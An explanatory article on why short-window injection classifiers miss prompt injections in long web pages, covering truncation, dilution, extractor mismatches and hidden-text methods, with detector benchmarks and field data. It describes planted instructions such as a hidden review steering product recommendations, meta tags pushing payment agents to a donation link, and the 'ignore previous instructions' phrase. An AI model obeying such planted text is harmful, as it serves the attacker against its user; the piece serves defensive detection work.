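# Scanning long web pages for prompt injection with short-window classifiers

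## Injection classifiers and why they read short inputs

An injection classifier is a small machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted to make a language model obey someone other than its user. Developers put these classifiers in front of chatbots, e-mail assistants and browser agents (programs that use a language model to open web pages and act on what it finds there). Most of these classifiers read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) in one pass. Many web pages are thousands of tokens long, and their underlying code runs to tens of thousands. To scan such a page, a developer has to choose which form of it to scan, cut it into pieces, score each piece and combine the scores into one decision.

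### An instruction on a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent which electric kettle to buy, and the agent opens a shopping guide that compares them. Someone has planted an instruction among the reviews for any AI assistant that reads the page to recommend a particular kettle. The language model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as the user's question. If the model follows it, the user gets the recommendation that person wanted and has no way of knowing that it was planted.

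This is indirect prompt injection: text placed in outside content, such as a web page, to make a language model obey whoever wrote the text instead of the user. The kettle is a mild case, since an injection can also instruct the model to forward a file or send money. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent met on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the 38,675 attacked pages in its benchmark, 32,187 contain one of these injections.

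*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent calls a tool and a classifier screens the returned text, such as a web page, before it enters the model's input. If the classifier flags the text, the system drops it or stops and asks a human. Developers like this defence because it requires no change to the agent or the language model. Chen and colleagues tried a gentler version, in which the agent receives a notice that the page was blocked and then continues the task.

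Wrong flags also harm the user. If the classifier flags a kettle guide that contains no injection, the user loses a good source and perhaps the whole answer. Liu counts a task as blocked when the classifier flags even one of the texts the agent needed for it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The score usually runs from 0 to 1. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a widely used pair of injection classifiers, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. Real text often scores in between, so the developer sets a threshold, with 0.5 a common default, and the system flags any item that scores above it.

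Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of attacked items that the classifier flags; the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags wrongly. In a made-up example, a developer tests a classifier on 200 attacked pages and 1,000 clean ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 180 attacked pages and 50 clean ones, so recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%. At a threshold of 0.9, it flags 140 attacked pages and 10 clean ones, so recall falls to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%. Raising the threshold can only lower each rate or leave it unchanged.

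Recall alone doesn't show how useful a classifier is, because one that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Developers therefore often quote recall at a fixed false-positive rate, typically 1%, but even that rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one page in a thousand carries an injection, then 100,000 pages include 100 attacked ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, a classifier with 70% recall catches 70 of them and also flags 999 clean pages, or about fourteen false alarms for each real catch. If the 1% rate applies to each 512-token piece instead of each page, a long clean page is more likely to be flagged, because each of its many pieces can trigger a false alarm.

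### How an encoder turns text into one score

Most injection classifiers in use are encoders, models that read a whole text at once and produce a numerical summary of it, whereas a chatbot's model writes a continuation. Many developers start from DeBERTa, an encoder built at Microsoft (He, Liu and colleagues, *DeBERTa*, 2020). They add a small output layer to the pre-trained model and train the result on examples of clean and malicious text.

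The computation goes like this. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and puts a special marker token in front. The model looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the base version. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version. In each layer a step called self-attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which says how strongly one token should influence the other, and rebuilds each vector as a weighted mixture of all of them. DeBERTa's particular contribution concerns these weights. He and colleagues observed that the words "deep" and "learning" depend on each other far more when they stand side by side than when they occur in different sentences, so they gave each token one vector for its content and further vectors for its distance from other tokens. Before scaling and normalising, the weight between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

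$$A_{i,j} = H_i H_j^\top + H_i P_{j|i}^\top + P_{i|j} H_j^\top$$

where $H_i$ is the content vector of token $i$ and $P_{i|j}$ encodes its position relative to token $j$. The terms compare content with content, content with position, and position with content.

After the last layer the marker token's vector has absorbed something from every other token, and classifiers commonly use it as a stand-in for the whole input. The output layer turns that vector into two numbers, $z_m$ for malicious and $z_b$ for benign, and the score is

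$$s = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m} + e^{z_b}}.$$

There is one score per pass, whether the input held ten tokens or five hundred. The classifier does not point to the offending sentence.

### Where 512 comes from

The 512-token limit comes partly from how encoders record each token's position, and is not part of that computation. BERT, the 2018 model from which this family descends, learns a vector for each position from 1 to 512 and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. It has no vector for position 513, so its input can't be longer than 512 tokens.

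DeBERTa is less strict about input length because it records the distances between tokens rather than their positions in the text. He et al. capped the distance at 512 during pre-training. Larger distances share the code for the cap, so the model can still run on longer inputs but cannot tell a token 600 places away from one 6,000 places away. They calculate that information can travel about a thousand tokens per layer, which gives the 24-layer version a theoretical maximum of 24,528 tokens. In their test on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 86.8% when they increased the input length from 512 to 768 tokens. This is some evidence that DeBERTa can handle modestly longer inputs, but it doesn't show how the model performs at 8,000 tokens.

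Training length is probably the better explanation for classifiers built on DeBERTa. A developer who trains on inputs of up to 512 tokens, and picks the threshold on inputs of the same length, doesn't know what the scores mean at 5,000 tokens. In the card for *prompt guard oss small*, another injection classifier, NeuralTrust advises users to cut inputs at 512 tokens "so the input matches training".

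Attention also takes more time and memory as inputs get longer. A text of $N$ tokens needs $N \times N$ weights in each of the parallel copies of attention in every layer. That is about 262,000 weights for 512 tokens and 64 million for 8,000 tokens, or 244 times as many for not quite 16 times as much text. The rest of each layer grows only in proportion to the length, so the total time rises less steeply than the number of weights. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a system that uses encoders to sort requests between language models, reports that a long-input encoder on a single NVIDIA L4 graphics card took about 94 milliseconds for one request of 1,000 tokens. One request of 8,000 tokens took about 3,525 milliseconds, or 37 times as long for eight times the text. The card ran out of memory when given ten of the 8,000-token requests at once.

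A 512-token window has mostly been enough for developers of injection classifiers. They want a filter that runs before every call to a language model, so it has to be small and quick, and the attacks they train on are short. Liu searched the published training data of PIGuard, a 2025 classifier, for material from two public attack collections. The data contained 1,116 full e-mails, tables and code answers from one collection, with a median length of 715 characters, and 111 prompts from the other, with a median of 178. At roughly four characters per English token, a typical example fills less than half of the window, so a longer window would have been mostly empty during training.

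*PISanitizer* (2025) proposes a way to protect models that read long texts. It argues that most prompt injection defences assume a short context and do much worse on a long one, where the injected instruction is a small part of the text.

### Prompt Guard 1 and 2

Meta's Prompt Guard models are a good reference point because their documentation discusses both the short window and what to do about it. The original model, documented in Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), is now of historical interest. It sorts text into three classes: "jailbreak" for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, "injection" for out-of-place commands addressed to a language model, and "benign" for everything else. Meta advised developers to filter only jailbreaks from their own users, who may reasonably want to give a chatbot orders, and to filter both jailbreaks and injections from third-party content,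 where nobody expects orders.

The model's name refers to 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Another 192 million are in the table that assigns a vector to each token, so the full model is about three times as large as its name suggests. It is still much smaller than a chatbot, and Meta noted that it runs without a graphics card. On test data from the same sources as its training data, it caught 99.5% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. On a separate set of documents with embedded instructions, which is much closer to the kettle guide, it caught 71.4% with a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

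Llama Prompt Guard 2 followed in 2025 in two sizes, with 86 and 22 million parameters (again excluding the token table). The larger model handles several languages, while the smaller one suits English and needs about a quarter of the computation. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a re-upload of Meta's card, reports that at a 1% false-positive rate the larger model catches 97.5% of the attacks in a private English benchmark and the smaller one 88.7%, compared with 21.2% for the 2024 model. But that benchmark consists of direct jailbreaks, the kind a user types. On text returned by an agent's tools, Liu measured 69.4% for the larger model on one benchmark and 57.9% on another.

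There are now only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta dropped the injection label because its developers found the objective "too broad to be useful", and the models now target explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The sentence planted in the kettle guide, a polite request to recommend one product over all others, is nearly word for word the example Meta gave for the injection label in 2024. It doesn't explicitly override earlier instructions, so it counts as benign under the 2025 definition. It might still score high, but a developer has no grounds to rely on that. If it also included "ignore your previous instructions", it would clearly count as malicious.

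In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, 4,180 of the 38,675 attacked pages, about 11%, contain explicit injections of the "ignore previous" type. Other types in their list, such as those that try to give the model a new role, may well fit Meta's definition too, so the explicit share is at least 11%. No method of splitting a page can recover an attack that the classifier would miss even when given the attack alone.

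Both generations can read at most 512 tokens in one pass, a limit called the window. Since 2024, Meta has advised developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel, so that the classifier can detect a violation anywhere in the text. The documentation leaves most of the details to the developer.

### How much current detectors read

Liu compared fifteen detectors in October 2026, running each with the settings in its model card. The windows below are therefore the documented ones, and the underlying networks may accept longer inputs. Sizes are for the full model, including the token table.

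| Detector | Year | Parameters | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 184M | 512 |
| JasperLS | 2023 | 184M | 512 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 184M | 512 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 2024 | 142M | 512 |
| TestSavant-L | 2024 | 184M | 512 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 279M | 512 |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 184M | 512 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2025 | 71M | 512 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 279M | 512 |
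| Prismor-1.5B | 2026 | 1.5B | 512 |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 68M | 1,024 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 2025 | 396M | 2,048 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 596M | 2,048 |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 308M | 2,048 |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 308M | 2,048 |

Ten of the fifteen detectors read 512 tokens, and nine of those ten are DeBERTa models. The longer windows came with newer base models such as ModernBERT, a redesign of BERT that takes 8,192 tokens. Newer detectors therefore tend to read more, but there are exceptions. Prismor dates from 2026 and has by far the most parameters in the table, but it reads only 512 tokens. BrowseSafe-Guard, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, is built on a general-purpose language model with 0.8 billion parameters and still scores each page through 512-token windows. They trained it on crops of text around the injection, which again suggests that training sets the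 window.

GuardionAI states that its ModernGuard-1 supports 8,000 tokens but recommends 2,048 as the best balance of safety and speed. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that a model may accept longer inputs than it can usefully scan.

### The size of a page

Suppose the kettle guide's page source (the HTML with all its tags, attributes, comments and scripts) is 60,000 tokens long, and its extracted text (the words left after removing the markup) is 8,000 tokens long. The guide and both figures are invented.

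Web pages that agents fetch to answer questions can run to many thousands of tokens. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for the pages used to test such a system. The raw HTML averaged more than 70,000 tokens, and the same pages converted to Markdown, a light text format, averaged nearly 8,000. For the web at large, the paper cites median figures from the HTTP Archive, which tracks the size of web pages. As of August 2025, the median was about 223,000 tokens with style sheets and scripts included, and about 9,000 with most of them removed.

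Many pages are much shorter. The median HTML document in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset drawn from the German academic web, has 337 tokens of extracted text, with a long tail of larger documents. The full extracted text of more than half the documents would fit in a single 512-token window. The kettle guide is long by comparison, and a 512-token window covers 6.4% of its extracted text and less than 1% of its source. A 2,048-token window, the longest in the table, covers about a quarter of the text and 3.4% of the source.

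## What happens when a page is longer than the window

A 512-token classifier can miss the review planted in the kettle guide in two ways. In truncation, the software drops everything beyond the window, so the classifier never receives the review. In dilution, the classifier receives the review along with so much harmless text that the score barely moves. Both failures give the attacked page a low score and are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

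### Truncation

A 512-token window holds 510 tokens of page text, because the tokenizer adds a marker token at each end. That is 6.4% of the guide's 8,000 tokens of extracted text and 0.85% of its source. The first 510 tokens of source probably contain the page title, descriptions for search engines and links to style sheets, but no review text.

If a planted instruction is 40 tokens long and equally likely to start anywhere in the extracted text, it has 7,961 possible starting points, and the whole instruction fits inside the window at only the first 471. A perfect classifier would catch 5.9% of such attacks, or 0.8% if it were given the page source instead. Real injections aren't spread evenly, but reviews and comments, the parts of a page that strangers can write, usually come well after the start.

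If the first 510 tokens are harmless, the page gets the same score whether it ends there or continues for another 7,490 tokens, so the score doesn't show whether the classifier processed the whole page.

Two settings in the tokenizer, the software that prepares text for the classifier, determine whether a long page is cut. Many developers run these classifiers with a library from Hugging Face, a company that also hosts the models, and Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* describes both settings. With `truncation=True`, the tokenizer cuts the text to the length given in `max_length`. If the developer gives no length, it uses the maximum recorded for the model, which is 512 tokens for BERT according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. Some models have no recorded maximum, and then the tokenizer cuts nothing.

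Truncation is off by default. On a long page, a BERT model stops with an error because it has only 512 learned positions, so the developer will notice the problem. A DeBERTa model may accept an entire 8,000-token page and return a score, even though nobody has checked the model's scores at that length.

Hugging Face notes that cutting text to the model's maximum length works "pretty well" in most cases. This is reasonable for film reviews, where the first few hundred words usually reveal the verdict, but in injection scanning an attacker may choose where the important words go. The sample code in the model card for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (ProtectAI v2 in the table above) still sets `truncation=True` and `max_length=512`. A developer who copies it and passes in a whole page will scan only the first 510 tokens.

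A developer could also keep both ends of the page, such as the first 255 tokens and the last 255, which leaves the 7,490 tokens in the middle unread. The chance that the 40-token instruction, placed at random, falls entirely within the scanned part drops from 5.9% to 5.4%, because it can now be cut off at two boundaries instead of one. Keeping both ends helps only if attacks cluster there, and an attacker who learns of the rule can put the instruction in the middle.

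### An injection after encyclopedia text

In 2024 the user gabrieleai reported on the Hugging Face page of ProtectAI v1, Protect AI's first DeBERTa detector, that the model failed to flag an injection placed after almost any Wikipedia article. The example in the post, *Long text is systematically not detected*, was four paragraphs about Wikimedia Commons followed by an order to ignore the previous instructions and return a snippet of Python code.

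A maintainer replied that one reason was the limited context length of BERT models. The team planned to experiment with longer windows, but the maintainer thought it better to try "different truncation techniques" when running the model. That suggestion is a good answer to the general complaint, because a long article fills the window by itself, and software that keeps only the beginning will drop an injection pasted at the end.

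Truncation doesn't explain the example, though. The posted text has about 290 words, or 370 to 460 tokens by the usual rules of thumb, so all of it, including the injection, very probably fitted in the window. The injection's wording is probably not the cause either. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, scored hundreds of single sentences with ProtectAI v1 and found that putting "Ignore all previous instructions." in front raised the average score from 0.107 to about 1. The detector reacts strongly to this kind of phrase when there is little other text around it. So the example most likely shows dilution, and no choice of truncation would have fixed it.

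Protect AI made most of its changes in LLM Guard, its open-source toolkit for running the detector. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, version 0.3.1 of November 2023 began truncating long prompts to the model's maximum length. Version 0.3.7, probably from January 2024 judging by its place in the list, added a slower option to match sentence by sentence. Version 0.3.12 of April 2024 added more match types and the v2 model. The usage example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* nevertheless selects the "full" match type, so a developer had to know about the sentence option and turn it on. A note beside the example suggests that switching might improve accuracy on longer prompts.

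When Protect AI announced v2, it promised models that could handle long inputs, but only to its commercial partners. AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard* reports that the open project's repository has since been archived, that its last release was in May 2025, and that Protect AI no longer maintains the models.

### Dilution inside the window

Heimann and colleagues at the contract-review company Ivo AI ran the experiment that the Wikimedia example shows is needed. They wrote four instructions in the style of a chatbot prompt and scored each one alone. Then they inserted each into 60 contracts, cut every contract into pieces that fit the detector's window, and scored all the pieces. The detector received the whole contract, so truncation cannot explain a missed instruction. The last column below counts only instructions that the detector flagged alone and contracts that it did not flag before the insertion.

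| Detector | Window (tokens) | Flagged alone | Flagged inside a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 512 | 2 of 4 | 90% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Wolf Defender | 2,048 | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| PIGuard | 512 | 4 of 4 | 54% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 512 | 4 of 4 | 9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 512 | 0 of 4 | n/a |

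ProtectAI v1 detected almost none of the injected instructions once they were surrounded by other text. V2 did little better, and its 9% detection rate rests on only 11 contracts, because it had wrongly flagged the other 49 before any instructions were inserted. The pieces did not overlap, so some instructions may have been split between two, but that can hardly explain a fall to 2%. Contracts are also full of legitimate commands ("the Supplier shall ..."), so they may hide an injection better than a shopping guide would. The table does show that the effect of dilution varies enormously between detectors, even those with the same window.

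Heimann and colleagues distinguish dilution from what they call absent representation, where the detector does not recognise the attack at all. The small Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the four instructions even when they were scored alone, so there was no signal to dilute. They also tested five other instructions written in legal language. When these were scored alone, four of the eight detectors in the table flagged none of them, and only ProtectAI v2 flagged more than two.

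Part of the explanation for dilution lies in the self-attention weights that decide how much each token contributes to the marker token's vector, and so to the score. If $a_j$ is the raw attention score of token $j$, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

and the weights add up to 1. If every token had the same raw score, a 40-token injection would receive all the weight when alone (ignoring the markers) but only 7.8% in a 510-token input. To win back half the weight, each of its tokens would need a raw score about 2.5 higher than the others, since $\ln(470/40) \approx 2.5$. A real encoder repeats this step over many layers, with several copies of attention in each, so the figures are only a rough picture. They do show that harmless text competes with the injection for a fixed total.

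The injection's small share of the text, the explanation given in *PISanitizer*, can't be the only reason classifiers miss it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) used ProtectAI v2 to score innocuously worded instructions, such as an order to answer in another language. The average score was 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. Biswas then surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of filler, roughly 150 tokens and well within the window. The average score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent, harmless prose, but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding, which is higher than for the instructions alone.

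So the kind of text around an injection matters at least as much as the amount. Ordinary sentences may attract attention that padding doesn't, though Biswas did not measure attention. The classifier may also have learned to give a low score to anything that looks like a normal document. Biswas found the effect in only one of the three detectors tested, because both Prompt Guard 2 models scored these instructions near zero with or without filler.

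Training a classifier on an attack as a short prompt doesn't seem to help it much in catching the same attack inside other text. Liu found 53 of the 62 attacks from one public collection in PIGuard's training data, all as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest.

A low threshold can still miss most attacks in documents, even if a diluted injection raises the score a little. Biswas set ProtectAI v2's threshold at 0.028, low enough to flag 1% of clean short prompts. On documents, the detector missed 69% of the attacks meant to change the model's behaviour and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean documents. Truncation could explain some of the misses, because Biswas put each attack at the end of its document and cut the input at 512 tokens. The missed attacks had scores very close to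 zero on average, so there is little room to catch them by lowering the threshold further.

### Why a longer input is no remedy

Turning truncation off and giving a DeBERTa classifier all 8,000 tokens would keep the injection in the input but dilute it much more. In the rough calculation above, the injection's share of the weight falls from 7.8% to 0.5%, and the lead its tokens need in raw score rises from about 2.5 to 5.3. Training on inputs of up to 512 tokens gives no reason to expect a lead that large.

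Few published tests vary only the length of the text. In one comparison in *LongPIBench* (2026), attacks on a defence that locates injected passages succeeded 13% of the time when the input was a paper's abstract and 45% when it was the full paper.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports the most detailed measurements by document length. Its detector, DeFuse, slides a very short window along the text and gives the document the highest score of any position. The test used e-mail text cut to seven lengths between 20 and 2,000 words, with 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each length and the injection in the middle. The probability that a random attacked document outscored a random clean one stayed above 99.7% at every length, whereas an earlier version of the encoder reached 94.9% at 2,000 words. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the new version flagged every clean document of 2,000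 words.

Training a classifier for longer inputs is different from running one past its limit. Horizon-Labs, which has a 2,048-token window, flagged 99% of the attacked contracts, and Liu notes that its training data included agent-style inputs. Wolf Defender has the same window length but flagged 67%, so window length alone doesn't determine the detection rate.

### A test to tell the failures apart

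A developer can find out which failure is present with one injection and one long clean page. The developer first scores the clean page, which should score low, then the injection alone, and then the page with the injection inserted at the start, in the middle and at the end.

Comparing each result with the clean page's score to several decimal places can show whether the injection reached the classifier. If the software removed the injection, the classifier received the same input as for the clean page and returns the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs. An injection that reached the classifier but was diluted usually changes the score, if only from 0.0021 to 0.0034.

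| Alone | Start | Middle | End | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The classifier doesn't recognise this injection |
| High | High | Same as clean page | Same as clean page | Truncation that keeps the beginning |
| High | High | Same as clean page | High | Truncation that keeps both ends |
| High | Low, but changed | Low, but changed | Low, but changed | Dilution |
| High | Low, but changed | Same as clean page | Same as clean page | Truncation, with dilution inside the window |

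ProtectAI v1 with truncation on would probably fall in the last row. Splitting the page into segments removes the truncation, but the dilution may persist within each segment. Splitting does not help in the first row, where the polite request in the kettle guide may well belong.

The test also needs a control, a harmless sentence of the same length scored alone and in the same three places. Some detectors flag text because it is short. When Heimann and colleagues scored clean contract text cut to different lengths, Prompt Guard 1's flag rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. A short injection could therefore score high alone only because it is short, and its lower score on a full page would look like dilution. Other detectors react to any inserted text. Horizon-Labs flagged 38% of previously unflagged contracts after the team added harmless text, so a high score at the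 start of the page counts as detection only if the harmless sentence scores low there. Results also differ between injections, so a developer should repeat the test with several before choosing a remedy.

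## Scanning page source or extracted text

A classifier will miss any injection that it doesn't receive, so it should receive at least everything that the agent's model will read. Extra text does less harm, though it takes more computation, adds chances of a false alarm, and may lead the system to block a page over an injection that the agent's model would never have received.

This rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because the words on a web page depend on the software that reads it. The kettle guide arrives as 60,000 tokens of source. A browser uses that source to draw the page for the user and to prepare a list of labels for screen readers, and a fetching tool may convert it into 8,000 tokens of Markdown for an agent. An instruction can appear in one of these forms and be missing from the others.

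### Four views of one page

A view is a form in which a model receives a page, such as page source, extracted text, a screenshot or the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is the browser's structured list of a page's elements and labels. It is made for screen readers but also suits many agents. Agents differ in which views they use. Chen and colleagues note that MindAct reads filtered HTML, AgentOccam reads accessibility trees and UI-TARS works from screenshots.

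The table shows what each view normally contains, though individual tools differ.

| Content | Page source | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HTML comments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alt text (descriptions of images) | Yes | Depends on the tool | Yes | No |
| Other attributes, such as `data-` fields | Yes | No | Mostly no | No |
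| Metadata and structured data | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | No |
| Text styled `display:none` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text written by scripts | After rendering | After rendering | Yes | Yes |
| Words inside a picture | No | No | No | Yes |

Attributes are values inside a tag, such as the description of an image. Plain-text extractors usually drop these descriptions, but Markdown's image syntax includes them, so a Markdown converter may keep them. Structured data is a machine-readable block of facts, such as a kettle's price and rating, that site owners provide for search engines.

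Page source contains nearly everything on a page, but the source that a server sends isn't always complete. For example, it may contain an empty box and a script that loads the reviews from another address. An agent with a real browser then reads reviews that a scanner downloading only the HTML never receives. This may be less common for reader comments than for other content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studies how planted comments could end up in training data, reports that comments generally appear in the static HTML of the pages it targeted.

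Screenshots cause a different problem because an attack on an image may contain no words. *SnapGuard* (2026), which describes a detector that works from screenshots, cites WebInject, an attack that changes a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. No text classifier can catch that attack, whether it scans the page source or the extracted text.

### Why extraction keeps hidden text

To read a page, software first parses the HTML into a tree. The words between the tags become text nodes under elements such as paragraphs. Comments are a separate kind of node, and attributes belong to the element whose tag contains them. A plain extractor collects only the text nodes, so it drops comments such as `<!-- recommend this kettle -->`.

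A plain text extractor keeps the words in `<p style="display:none">recommend this kettle</p>`. The styling stops a browser from drawing the paragraph, but the words are still an ordinary text node, and the extractor doesn't apply styling. For the same reason, it keeps white text on a white background and text one pixel high.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this by planting six instructions for AI assistants in a fake council page about bin collections: in a comment, in an image's alt text, in a `display:none` block, in white text on white, in a one-pixel element hidden from screen readers, and in a visible note. The comment and the alt text never reached a model. The other four reached it as text indistinguishable from the rest of the page. Going by the table above, an accessibility tree of the same page would have contained three of the six, and a screenshot only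 the visible note.

Saxton tested one page on one person's home system. The models did not follow the instructions on any of the three routes he tried, so his test illustrates how extraction works but provides little evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

### What rendering adds

Rendering means opening the page in a browser that runs its scripts and applies its styles. Afterwards, the DOM tree includes text written by scripts, and software can look up how each element is displayed. The simplest way to use this display information is the `innerText` property, which, unlike `textContent`, leaves out paragraphs hidden with `display:none`. Neither property checks colour, so both return white text on a white background.

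*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a defence that runs inside the browser and checks the computed style of each piece of text, including its opacity and position in the stacking order, so it can detect hidden text before the agent reads it. The prototype mainly checks opacity and font size and doesn't calculate colour contrast, so it would probably miss white text on a white background.

Checking styles one at a time is a losing game if attackers keep finding new ones. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists nine ways to hide text, including an image stacked on top of it and a font that draws every character as a blank. His tool compares words with pixels, so it doesn't need to know which of these an attacker used:

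1. It searches each block of text for phrases that resemble instructions to a language model.
2. If it finds one, it renders the part of the page that the block occupies and runs text recognition on the image.
3. It reports any suspicious words that are in the text but not in the image.

The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 test documents that Murray made, ten of which were HTML. It falsely flagged about 0.092% of the documents in a corpus of 3,402, which included every paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Papers have no drop-down menus or cookie banners, so shopping pages may well produce more false alarms.

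### Concealment as evidence

Text classifiers can't easily avoid false alarms on articles about prompt injection, because these articles contain the same sentences as attacks. When Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless passages in research papers, blog posts and security articles, and it had to add a language model and human reviewers to sort them. Knowing which text is hidden helps, because a tutorial shows its examples to the reader while an attacker often hides the instruction. Plain extraction loses this difference. Murray makes the same point about his own paper, which contains many visible prompts and no hidden ones.

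But hidden text is too common to count as an attack by itself. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that an agent receives but a person can't see. After filtering out known harmless markers, it still found such text in 3.4% of them, nearly all of it in HTML comments. A scanner that treated hidden text as proof of an attack would flag all of these items. This is why Murray's tool is right to look first for text that reads like an instruction and only then check whether it is hidden.

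### When the scanner and the agent use different extractors

Developers can also break the rule by accident, because extractors differ in what they keep as a page's content. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that Trafilatura returns plain text by default, while html2text returns Markdown with headings and links. It also quotes a dataset team's finding that another extractor, Resiliparse, keeps about 10% more text than Trafilatura. On the kettle guide, that would be about 800 more tokens, enough for twenty 40-token injections.

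The gap can be much larger on particular pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) shows that jusText removed the code blocks from a programming tutorial, while Resiliparse and Trafilatura kept them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three extractors on pages from Iocaine, a program that traps web crawlers in endless generated pages. Each page consists of a title, metadata and links. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages, while the other two kept the link text.

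If a developer scanned those pages with Trafilatura but gave the agent another extractor's output, the classifier would score an empty string while the agent read a page full of text. An empty extraction should therefore count as a failed scan, even though it will probably score like a clean page.

Extractors try to remove boilerplate, and they are particularly likely to drop reviews and comments because a comment section can look like boilerplate. In simulations for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 71.9% of planted comments survived extraction with Resiliparse. Suppose the kettle agent reads page source and the scanner reads Resiliparse's output. If the guide's reviews survive extraction at the same rate as those comments, the scanner has a 28.1% chance of never receiving the planted review.

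*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested ten popular extractors on office files and found 31 kinds of content on which the extracted text and the visible document disagree. In 19, an extractor returned something people can't see, such as a hidden slide, and in the other 12 it dropped something they can see, such as a footnote. To make the scanner's text match the agent's, a developer needs to use the same version of the same extractor with the same settings.

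### Where injections sit on real pages

How much these differences matter depends on where people put injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet servers, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

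| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| HTML elements | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

HTTP headers, the fields a server sends before the page, are outside all four views. Most of these injections were in custom fields with names such as `X-AI`. A scanner can ignore the headers if the agent's tool passes on only the page, but it needs to check them if the tool returns the server's raw response.

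Of the 7,500 injections found elsewhere, about 39% were in structured data, comments or metadata, most of which a plain extractor drops. This is harmless if the agent also reads only extracted text, but if the agent reads page source, a scanner limited to extracted text will miss those attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a serious example, a page found by the security company Forcepoint whose meta tags tried to steer AI agents with payment powers towards a donation link.

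Injections in ordinary HTML elements were usually hidden as well. Khodayari and colleagues revisited these pages in January 2026 and could still check 2,939 of the 4,608 injections. Styling hid 2,703 of them, or 92%. The most common methods, which were often combined, were poor colour contrast (2,397 injections), an overlapping element (1,860), a position outside the visible area (1,802) and tiny text (1,358). Only 281 used `display:none` or a similar property.

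The last figure means that an accessibility tree would not filter out most of these hidden injections, because it omits `display:none` text but generally keeps text that is merely pale, tiny or covered. The contrast figure also suggests that *The Cognitive Firewall* leaves out the check it needs most. That figure may be somewhat inflated, though, because the study counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 as hidden. Accessibility guidelines usually set 4.5 as the minimum, and most people can read text that falls a little short of it.

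By contrast, BrowseSafe++, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, labels the injection's location as an ordinary paragraph, a user's post, a shared document or a message in 33,151 of its 38,675 attacked pages (86%). It labels the location as an HTML comment in 246 pages and as hidden text in 586.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the samples. Site operators planted about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, often to annoy or deter crawlers, and users' posts and comments accounted for less than 2%. Chen and colleagues drew most of theirs from pages that people's browser agents had opened, including e-mail and shared documents that a public crawler can't reach. The kettle review is closer to the injections in Chen and colleagues' sample. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their keyword search misses injections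 that avoid the listed phrases, as the kettle review might.

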